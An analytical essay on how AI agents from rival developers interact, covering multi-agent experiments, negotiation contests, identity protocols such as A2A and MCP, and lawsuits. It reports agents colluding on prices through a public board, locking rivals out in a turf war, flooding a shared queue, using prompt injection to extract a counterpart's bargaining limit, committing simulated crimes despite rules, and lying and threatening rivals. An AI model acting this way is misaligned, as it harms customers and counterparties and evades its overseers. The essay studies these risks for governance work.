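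The contest's obvious flaw, for the users, is that nobody consulted them. If all three work for one company, a manager can sort it out the next morning. If they work for three companies, two of them will find that their agents lost the project in a contest whose scoring a competitor's agent had tried to bias. When rivals' agents meet, stopping to call their humans is slower but looks much safer.

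### Shared files, queues and prices

Agents can get in one another's way even when they share a goal. In another part of the study, Anthropic had teams of agents build a text-based fantasy game together over 12 hours. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 team 980. Most were never merged, often because they conflicted with other changes. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 team merged its work while also sharing files.

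This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that plain miscoordination will fade as models improve. Telling the agents how to organise themselves did much less. Anthropic tried assigning roles to teams and making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference.

A queue is harder to share, because an agent that asks more often is more likely to get a free slot. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, which made some sense for each agent but together overwhelmed the system. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

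Part of the trouble was that the agents were so alike. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. People facing the same queue would have tried different things, and some would have taken a break. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude, but much less than people do.

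In the pricing game, the problem was instead that the agents cooperated too well. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which they each bought wholesale for 10, and each had orders to maximise its own profit. In this setup, which economists call Bertrand competition, each seller has a reason to undercut the others by a penny if customers buy from the cheapest, so prices should fall to about 10. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every means of direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board where they listed their goods.

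A little arithmetic shows why the board was enough. Let *n* sellers share a total profit of *P* per round at the high price. A seller that undercuts takes nearly all of *P* once, after which the others cut their prices too and everyone's profit falls to about zero. A seller that holds the price gets *P*/*n* now and in every later round. If *d* is the chance of another round, holding the price pays when

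*P*/*n* × 1/(1 − *d*) ≥ *P*, which is the same as *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With three sellers the chance has to be at least 67%, and with eight about 88%. This assumes that the others notice every price cut, which a public board guarantees. In the restaurant game, a high chance of detection helps agents keep a rule that benefits everyone, but here it helps them keep prices up at the customers' expense.

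The agents didn't always cooperate, even when cooperating would have benefited them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Claude agents tend to act alike, and the setting determines whether that helps or hurts the group, so it would be wrong to describe them as simply cooperative or simply selfish.

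In July 2026, France's competition authority relayed several companies' concern that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude, according to Clubic.

### Bargaining for other people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the December 2025 market in which 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents posted goods and haggled on Slack, and closed deals without checking back with the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, counted for real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

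People with Opus agents closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, about 30% more than the $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the goods sold, but comparisons of the same item also favored Opus, which got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Fairness ratings showed that the people who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

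Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect after accounting for initial asking prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices (201 people, according to Clubic) each brought in a book to give away. Each employee talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded for them. The employees also ranked ten books so that the researchers could see how well the agents understood them. The agents' rankings agreed with the employees' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good after such a short chat. Anthropic also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they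 knew too little about the people they served.

Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also try to make sure everyone went home with a book. Clubic reports that, on a score based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents did 0.02 points better than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus did 0.12 points better than agents running on Haiku.

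The choice of model mattered six times as much as the instruction to be cooperative or ruthless, but the instruction still changed what the agents did. Cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones, and their owners lost very little as a result. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules of restraint, although only a summer book was at stake and the traders were colleagues.

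For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to compete for prizes by writing instructions for bargaining agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and bargained with all the others over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The analysis covers about 120,000 negotiations, and NDTV Profit reports a later total of more than 180,000. The researchers scored each agent on how much it won for itself, how much value the deal created for both sides, how satisfied the other agent was and how quickly the two agreed.

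The agent that gained the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that got the other agent to reveal its bargaining limit. It then pressed for terms close to that limit. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for the other side's satisfaction, which hurt its overall result. The agent with the best combined performance prepared carefully before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both its own gains and the other side's satisfaction.

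Vaccaro and colleagues also used a second model, GPT-4.5, to rate how warm or dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached more deals, which left them better off overall in the negotiations over leases and jobs, where both sides could gain. Within completed deals, warm agents got a smaller share and dominant agents got a larger one.

Prompt injection lowered an agent's score because the judges counted the other agent's satisfaction, so these results don't show that honesty is the better strategy in general. A landlord's agent that will never meet the tenant's agent again has no such reason to care about the other side's satisfaction. The competition studied single encounters, and the researchers leave open what happens when agents remember one another. GPT-4o-mini is also old and weak by 2026 standards, and newer agents may resist this trick better.

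Agents still aren't very good at spotting a liar. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the lies by comparing them, but nobody had told it to expect any. Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time even at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

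More suspicion is at best a partial remedy. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17–36%. For a group to choose correctly, an agent had to share what it alone knew, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. An agent trained to distrust whatever it hears from other agents would probably do worse at this.

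### Agents from different developers

Every agent in Anthropic's experiments was a Claude, and every agent in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic also sells the model it tested. Much of what it published is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe, but outsiders have not repeated the turf war with other models and a different referee.

The bigger limit is that copies of one model can predict each other unusually easily. When a Mythos 5 agent proposes a contest, the other two agents are copies that would have found the same proposal reasonable. The 98% truce rate is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one of the three ran on a rival's model. Anthropic counts a truce only if all three agents agree, so a single holdout would prevent one.

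Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, did mix agents from different developers. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a startup that sells AI to businesses (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. They had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking and trading. They had to find energy to stay alive, and could vote on laws, on money and on removing one another.

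The researchers ran the town with five populations. Four each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every population received the same written rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The rules appeared in a constitution, in the agents' instructions and on the forbidden tools, but the software still let the agents use those tools.

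| Population | Alive after 15 days | Thefts, assaults and arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Very few |
| Grok | 0 of 10 (gone within 4 days) | About 180 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | More than 350 |

The survival figures come from Akkil and colleagues. The crime counts for Grok come from Angelo, those for Gemini from Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*, and those for the mixed town from heise online's *Research simulation*. Survival is a poor measure of peace, since the Gemini agents all lived despite attacking and robbing one another throughout, while the GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules and died out.

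The mixed-model town held more votes than any other town but agreed on less. Its crime rose quickly and then levelled off, which didn't happen in any of the single-model towns. The last three agents passed a proposal to create a fourth, drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter to the new agent, but it never appeared.

Akkil and colleagues argue from this town that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, because agents on the same model behaved differently among agents on other models than among themselves. If they are right, a developer can't promise how its agents will treat a rival's agents after testing them only with each other.

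The crime total alone doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other, though. The Gemini agents committed about 4.5 crimes each per day, and the Grok agents at least as many while they survived. Five such agents in a mixed town could commit about 340 crimes in 15 days without influencing anybody. Deaths would have lowered that number, so some influence seems likely, but the total is not far from what a simple mixture might produce. Comparing individual agents gives better evidence, but with ten agents and four models, at most a few agents ran on each model. The published figures also describe only one representative run per town. The researchers ran each version several times and report that the broad pattern held while the numbers changed.

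Four fairly cheap models in an invented town are also quite different from two companies' purchasing agents. Akkil and colleagues note that such mixed populations have remained rare in research. Developers' own safety reports also contained almost no tests with several agents as of late August 2026, according to Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena.

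### What a rule could change

A shared rule would probably have helped most at the start of the turf war. The agents fought because they mistook conflicting orders for sabotage, and many stopped once they understood this. A rule could require an agent to check whether others are working on a shared machine before changing it, to announce its orders, and never to lock another agent out. If their orders conflicted, both agents would stop and each would contact its own human. Such a rule would resemble the signalling clause in the 1972 naval agreement, and would also prohibit the tournaments unless the users had agreed to one. Anthropic's study compared models rather than rules, so we can only guess how much such a rule would help.

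The queue needs a limit on how often each agent may make requests. The queue's operator can see every request and refuse those over the limit, so this rule doesn't depend on the agents' goodwill. A ban on prompt injection would be as easy to write but harder to enforce, because the victim may not notice the hidden commands. They stay in the messages, however, so anyone who keeps and checks the transcripts can find them afterwards.

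A code agreed between the agents' developers is poorly suited to preventing price-fixing, because the sellers in the pricing game already shared a rule, which was to keep prices up. Competition law and the customers' own agents are more promising checks. Conduct rules also would not remove Opus's advantage over Haiku, because the stronger agent did nothing wrong. At most, a rule could require each side to disclose which model it is using.

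Other failures come from the agents' dispositions, meaning how a model tends to behave whatever the rules say. The best evidence is Emergence World, where all five populations read the same prohibitions and the number of crimes ranged from none to 683. Anthropic's researchers believe that their models understand in the abstract that other parties have their own motives, but aren't disposed to act on that understanding without a prompt. Rules could still help, because a rule is a kind of prompt. The cooperative book traders did change their behaviour when their instructions changed.

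Training can change dispositions more deeply, but it can also create new problems. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena after training meant partly to make it harder to exploit. He expects training for teamwork to make collusion easier and training for competition to make conflict worse. A developer that trains its agents to back down also takes a risk if its rivals don't do the same, because in the turf war, an agent that has already stood down is the easiest to lock out.

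## How one agent can tell what it has met

A warship's flag, hull number and call sign are believable because few organisations can build a destroyer. An agent reaches a website or another agent as text, and any program can send any text. For its identity to be believable, an agent needs a name that can be traced to an organisation that will answer for it, and something that makes the name hard to copy.

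Every later part of a conduct protocol depends on that name. An agent can't give way to fellow members of a code unless it can tell who they are. A developer that wants to warn a rival has to know which rival to call, and investigators have to know whose logs to ask for. Victims also need the name to retaliate. A 56% chance of meeting again made the naval rules worth keeping, but that chance would have to rise to 71% if victims could connect the offender to a lasting name only half the time.

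### An exchange under the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a communication protocol that Google published in April 2025. More than 150 organisations now support it. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant's agent that urgently needs ingredients and orders them from suppliers' agents. Under the first stable version, which Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains for programmers, an order for tomatoes would go roughly like this:

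1. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed place on its website. The card gives the agent's name, the company behind it, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the way a caller must log in. The restaurant's agent fetches the card and reads it.

2. The restaurant's agent sends a message asking for 20 kilos of tomatoes by six the next morning. A message can contain text, files, links or structured data.

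3. The supplier's agent opens a task, which has its own number and a state that the restaurant's agent can check. The task is submitted or in progress, or on hold until someone supplies more information or permission. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

4. The supplier's agent returns an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. Here it would be a confirmed order with a price and a delivery time.

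The pause for permission matters most for conduct. If the supplier's agent needs a person's approval, it pauses the task and explains why, but pausing doesn't authorise anything. The restaurant's agent can agree, refuse, or pause its own task and pass the request to whoever gave it the job.

The restaurant's agent never sees the other agent's model, tools, memory or plans, so competitors can deal with one another through A2A without exposing their products. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that this secrecy makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to decide who is liable.

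### What a card proves

Anyone can publish a card that claims to belong to a wholesaler. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that orders go to the attacker instead. The visiting agent also has to read the card's description of the agent, which can contain a prompt injection.

A signature lets a visitor detect changes to a copied card. The supplier's software puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields make no difference, and signs it with the supplier's private key. The visitor fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the content.

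A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this card. It doesn't verify the card's claims, including the company's name and the list of skills, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls "largely a descriptive concept". The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare's narrower account is more accurate, in that the signature protects the card and the visitor must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. That decision is fairly easy if the key sits on a web domain that the restaurant already knows, but a stranger's key shows only that the same stranger has come back.

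According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, signing a card is also optional and visitors should check any signature they find, but each operator has to choose which signers to accept. A2A has no standard registry where an agent could look up signers.

The card also describes only the agent that receives a request. The agent that sends the request doesn't have to publish a card, and logs in by the method that the receiver's card requires. So A2A works best when both parties have chosen to use it, whereas Amazon's dispute over Meta's Muse concerns an agent that Amazon never invited.

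### The Model Context Protocol, and who governs both

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data rather than to other agents. The restaurant's agent would use it to read its own stock list before ordering. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents. MCP treats whatever it connects to as a tool, so it is of little help when that tool is a rival's agent with its own instructions.

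Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and A2A joined it there on 17 August 2026.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) examines who makes decisions at the foundation. The charter allows up to eight "platinum" members, and each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The eight are Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Platinum membership costs $350,000, according to Blocks and Files' *A2A and AAIF emerge as rival blueprints*. Gold members, the next tier, share one board seat, and the remaining members have none. MCP's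 two lead maintainers have the final say over it for life. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter for the foundation's first three years.

The paper compares MCP's governance with that of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols. Ten randomly chosen contributors appoint the IETF's leaders, and a similar group can remove them. The IETF is less open in practice than in principle, since the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards in the 2010s. Still, its contributors can remove a leader they dislike, which MCP's contributors can't do.

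Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused this power, and they accept that a small group may improve security faster. Three of the leading developers sit on the board, so they could add a field for identity or conduct with little formality. But neither Meta nor any Chinese company is among the eight. Alibaba has a share in one seat because it joined as a gold member in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). The companies left out would have some reason to distrust a conduct rule their competitors wrote.

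### What the standards cannot express

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five protocols against six things agents would need to govern themselves as a group. Besides MCP, A2A and IBM's protocol, it covers the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. None of the five fully supports any of the six. All five lack voting and a way to record dissent, but two unacquainted agents negotiating a sale don't need to vote. Three of the other findings matter more for encounters between rivals.

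| Protocol | Membership | Escalation to a human | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| IBM's protocol | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Partial |

A2A has no membership rules, meaning rules for admitting and removing participants. An agent takes part by publishing a card, so the protocol has no standard way to show that an agent has joined a code of conduct or that the other members have expelled it. A2A also lacks an audit trail, meaning a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. It can label the steps of a task so that engineers can follow them, but each side keeps its own records and can edit them before a dispute.

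The escalation column looks too harsh. Kang and Diponegoro require a protocol to define when a decision goes to a human and how it gets there. A2A doesn't define when, but its hold for permission provides a route, which seems to deserve a "partial" on their scale.

They also judge only what each specification defines. An agent in Anthropic's turf war could have sent "my orders are to rewrite this service in Rust" as an ordinary A2A message. The protocol would have delivered it, but the receiving agent would have had no agreed way to respond. Programmers could use A2A extensions to define what such messages mean, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed or built an extension for governance. They think the gap could narrow considerably within six to twelve months.

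### Why internet security came late

The early internet had the same problem. Its basic protocols could not verify where a message came from, and in 1989 the researcher Steve Bellovin described how an attacker could pose as a trusted computer and run commands on another machine. The designers had built the network for a small community of academics who largely trusted one another.

Bucknall and colleagues show how slowly the repairs spread. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check which site it has reached, became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default. Payment pages had adopted it early because the card industry insisted. Other sites' owners found the necessary certificate expensive and hard to install, and they lost almost nothing by leaving their sites unprotected. That changed when a project called Let's Encrypt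 gave certificates away, browsers began to warn visitors about unprotected sites, and the US government required HTTPS on its own sites. DNSSEC, which protects the directory that turns website names into network addresses, dates from 2005, and adoption is still in single-digit percentages, partly because each adopter gains little until others join.

Agents' signatures face this problem too. An agent gains nothing by signing if websites ignore the signature, and a website gains little by checking signatures if few agents sign. The history of HTTPS suggests that adoption will come first where a powerful party, such as a large shop or a card network, can make unsigned agents worse off.

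Old methods already linger in MCP. Its first system for letting agents register with a server was hard to build correctly, and a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues found flaws in it on 96.6% of the servers tested. In November 2025 MCP's maintainers moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing connections would not break. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have measured a wider backlog of unfixed security problems in MCP.

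### Identifiers and signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for identifying automated visitors to websites. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its web domain. Each request from the agent carries a signature that covers the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so someone who copies the request can't reuse it on another site or after it expires. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. This links the visitor to a domain, which is much stronger evidence of identity than a line of text that anyone can type, but it doesn't reveal whom the agent works for or what it intends to do. The IETF set up a working group on the method in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way that year, before the standard was finished.

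Other proposals give each agent its own name. ANP uses decentralised identifiers, which are names that the holder proves with a cryptographic key and doesn't have to register with a central authority. ERC-8004, still a draft in mid-2026, adds public registers of agents, the ratings they have received and checks by outsiders. Storing these records on a blockchain makes them hard to alter but doesn't ensure that they are accurate, since an operator with ninety agents could have them praise one another.

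Government bodies are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. By October the initiative had supported a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and agents, and a request for comments on agents' security. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have also begun work on standards for agents. NIST's stated aims include American dominance "at the technological frontier", which is awkward because Chinese developers would also need to accept a shared identifier.

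Agreement on the principle of traceable identity is easier to find. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, includes it among ten principles for managing agents. The statement's more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

Formal standards bodies have also failed before to replace protocols that were already in use. In the 1980s, governments and large vendors backed an official alternative to the internet's protocols, which committees tried to specify completely before anyone built it. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were organising their work by email over the protocols they meant to replace. Bucknall and colleagues expect slow official processes to lose again to whatever industry is already using, so NIST's decision to work with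 the industry protocols seems sensible.

### Copies, stolen keys and missing developers

A deployer can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. If they all sign with the same key, the signature identifies the deployer but not the copy that broke the rule. If each copy has its own key, anyone who copies an agent's files may also copy its key. Because A2A hides the model, a deployer can replace the model behind a card without visitors knowing, leaving them to trust a record from a different model. When a company combines two agents into one, none of these standards specifies which agent's promises and penalties carry over.

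The simplest remedy is to hold the deployer responsible for everything that acts under its name, and to number the copies so that investigators can tell them apart. Each agent would then be identified by its deployer and copy number, much as a ship is identified by its flag and hull number. This also covers mergers, since the deployer remains after its agents have changed.

A stolen key produces a valid signature. Moltbook's exposed database allowed strangers to post as other people's agents, and no check on the messages would have revealed it. Short-lived signatures and a quick way to cancel keys limit the damage, but A2A leaves the handling of cancelled keys to each operator. Software with a genuine identity can also turn malicious. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved well for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users'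 emails to an outside server.

A company that serves its model over the internet can investigate a complaint and cut off the customer. It can do neither with an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and is running on their own computer, and that user may also have removed the model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and they list tools for tracing harmful models and their actions as a research priority. Until such tools work, a protocol that relies on the developer's name will miss agents that run on these models. A website can still ask for the deployer's signature and give visitors without one less access.

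All of this identification has a drawback for users. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal to the IETF, warns that an Agent Card reveals all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who views it, and that showing the same card everywhere lets others track the agent. It proposes cards that let an agent reveal only selected parts while keeping the signature valid. The draft was due to expire in September 2026. Its criticism that A2A lacks cryptographic checks predates the signing rules in A2A's stable version, but the tracking problem remains.

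The privacy risk depends on whose name the agent signs with. A travel company's signature reveals little about any one of its million customers, but a person who runs an agent at home may be identifying himself to every site it visits. If an agent used a different lasting name for each site, a shop would still recognise a returning cheat, and shops could not easily combine their records of an honest customer. However, other shops would not recognise a cheat that one shop had expelled.

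### Amazon against Perplexity

These methods all assume that a company wants others to recognise its agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from the parts of the site that need a login, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity then declined to send the line of text that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

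A little arithmetic shows why a company might refuse. Suppose that a purchase is worth *V* to the assistant's maker and that the shop blocks every agent that declares itself. Declaring then earns nothing. An undeclared agent earns *V* unless the shop catches it, which happens with probability *c* and costs the maker a penalty *L*. Staying silent pays as long as

(1 − *c*)*V* > *cL*.

If a shop catches one undeclared agent in ten, the penalty must be at least nine times the value of the purchase to remove the incentive to stay undeclared. Declaring can get an agent shut out of a shop, whereas a warship can show its flag without being shut out of the high seas. Shops could make declaring more attractive by admitting declared agents on reasonable terms.

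Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws over its Comet assistant. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts, though the order was on hold during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. They added that a ban would "impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case,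 but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to operate without identifying themselves. The judges limited it to the facts before them, and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that websites may still rely on their terms of service and on technical barriers. The ruling does treat the user, rather than the developer, as primarily the one who acted. That suits a law against hacking, but it would be a poor basis for a conduct protocol, because users can't correct how their agents behave.

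Amazon has since amended its suit. In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). It remains unsettled whether a shopping agent must tell the shop that it is an agent.

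## Rules of conduct between agents, and whether agents keep them

An agent that has checked a visiting agent's signature may know whose agent it has met, but it still needs to know how to treat the visitor. For now, its own developer decides that. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Under both documents, a message from someone else's agent is information the model may use, not an order.

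### What developers tell their agents about others

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates Claude's principals from everyone else it deals with. The principals are Anthropic, the deployer (which Anthropic calls the operator) and the user. Another company's agent is a "non-principal agent", and so is a second copy of Claude that works for somebody else. Claude should be courteous to such agents if they are courteous too. It doesn't have to obey them, and may treat them with suspicion once they clearly show ill intent. When Claude negotiates with a person on a user's behalf, it should be honest and considerate towards that person without representing their interests. Anthropic wants Claude to apply the same values when it deals with other AI systems.

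OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Fixed rules that nobody can override rank highest, followed by OpenAI's own messages to the model, the deployer's instructions (OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer"), the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. Messages from a rival's agent would normally reach the model as one or the other, so the model should ignore any orders in them unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. For example, a traveller could tell an assistant to do whatever the hotel's agent asks at check-in.

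On paper, this protects both companies' agents against prompt injection. It also makes a conduct protocol difficult, because a rival agent's request to "please stop, our orders conflict" has no authority. The duty to stop has to come from the agent's own developer, deployer or user, and the user would often gain if the agent carried on. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the level that is easiest to override. It keeps fixed rules mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the ranking itself. A promise to rivals would be of little use to them unless it ranked above the user's instructions.

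Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. But its *Claude's Constitution* also says that clear rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to identify, and a model harder to manipulate. Those advantages matter more between rivals than within one company. The American and Soviet navies left the safe distance between ships to each commander's judgement and ended up arguing about it, but violations of their ban on aiming guns at each other's ships were hard to dispute when caught on film.

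### The norms Anthropic is drafting

Anthropic expects to write more detailed guidance for settings with several AI models, and some of that work seems to have begun. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking, that Anthropic is consulting law firms on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic is following the example of lawyers, who represent one client but still respect a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit, the company is considering how often an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation, and how it can judge whether another AI system is reliable without becoming increasingly suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment, and the details may well change.

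One idea is a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and aims, and the rules that the agent must follow. Clubic compares it to the mandate in French law, which the Civil Code has regulated since 1804. Under a mandate, one person authorises another to act in their name, but only within its terms. An AI agent isn't a person in law, but the document could serve a similar purpose. A hotel's agent could check that an engineering firm had authorised a booking for one employee. If the firm's agent then reserved twenty rooms, both companies could prove that it had exceeded its authority.

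Deciding what to show the other agent is difficult. If the document says the firm would pay up to €150, the hotel's agent will ask for €150. The hotel's agent should therefore see the firm's agent's authority and the rules it follows, while the price limit stays sealed unless there is a dispute. Even then, the signature proves only that the user gave these instructions, and the agent may not follow them.

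A developer that sets the norms alone could also gain power over the market. Clubic reports that in July 2026 France's competition authority called for open standards for shopping by AI agents, so that no dominant company could dictate the market's rules.

### Rules that no agent gains by breaking

In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin imagine designers from competing companies who meet to agree on how their machines will negotiate. Each designer then builds whatever machine best serves their own company, so the rules can't depend on goodwill. Rosenschein and Zlotkin want the rules to be efficient, meaning that the machines don't miss a deal that would help one side and hurt neither. They also want the rules to be stable, meaning that no designer can gain by building a machine that departs from the agreed strategy.

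One of their examples is a telephone that asks several carriers to bid for each call. Suppose the call costs carrier A 10 cents, carrier B 14 and carrier C 17. If the phone picks the lowest bid and pays that amount, A does best to bid 13, but to do so it has to guess B's costs. The carriers then have a reason to spy on one another and hide their own costs.

Under another rule, the lowest bidder still wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. A bids 10 cents, wins and is paid 14. If it bid 12, it would still be paid 14, and if it bid 15, it would lose the call. B could win only by bidding less than 10, and would then be paid 10 cents for a call that costs it 14. Each carrier does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to trust them.

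This rule stops a carrier from cheating alone but doesn't stop a cartel. If B bids 17 instead of 14, it loses nothing, since it wasn't going to win, and A now earns 17. A can do the same for B on another call. Claude agents have colluded using only a public price board, so developers should expect this. The example also relies on the phone to apply the rule. Agents that meet in a shared repository may have nothing to apply it for them, and their orders may not have a price.

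### When both sides want to be fair

Agents can fail to agree even if neither is trying to cheat. Suppose two firms' agents, A and B, share a testing server and can divide its time in two ways. The first gives A a payoff of 6 and B a payoff of 2. The second gives each a payoff of 3. If they can't agree, both get 0. A's developer trained it to seek the largest total, so it proposes the first division, which totals 8 rather than 6. B's developer trained it to seek equal shares, so it proposes the second. If each agent treats the other's refusal as a breach and punishes it, both get 0, which is worse for each than accepting the other's proposal.

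Julian Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They trained simple learning agents with methods known to produce cooperation, but the agents failed to cooperate when they held different norms about which outcome was fair. Agents built to switch between norms cooperated significantly more. Some failures remained, because flexible agents can be exploited. If one agent always gives way in the end, the other agent's developer has a reason to train that agent never to give way.

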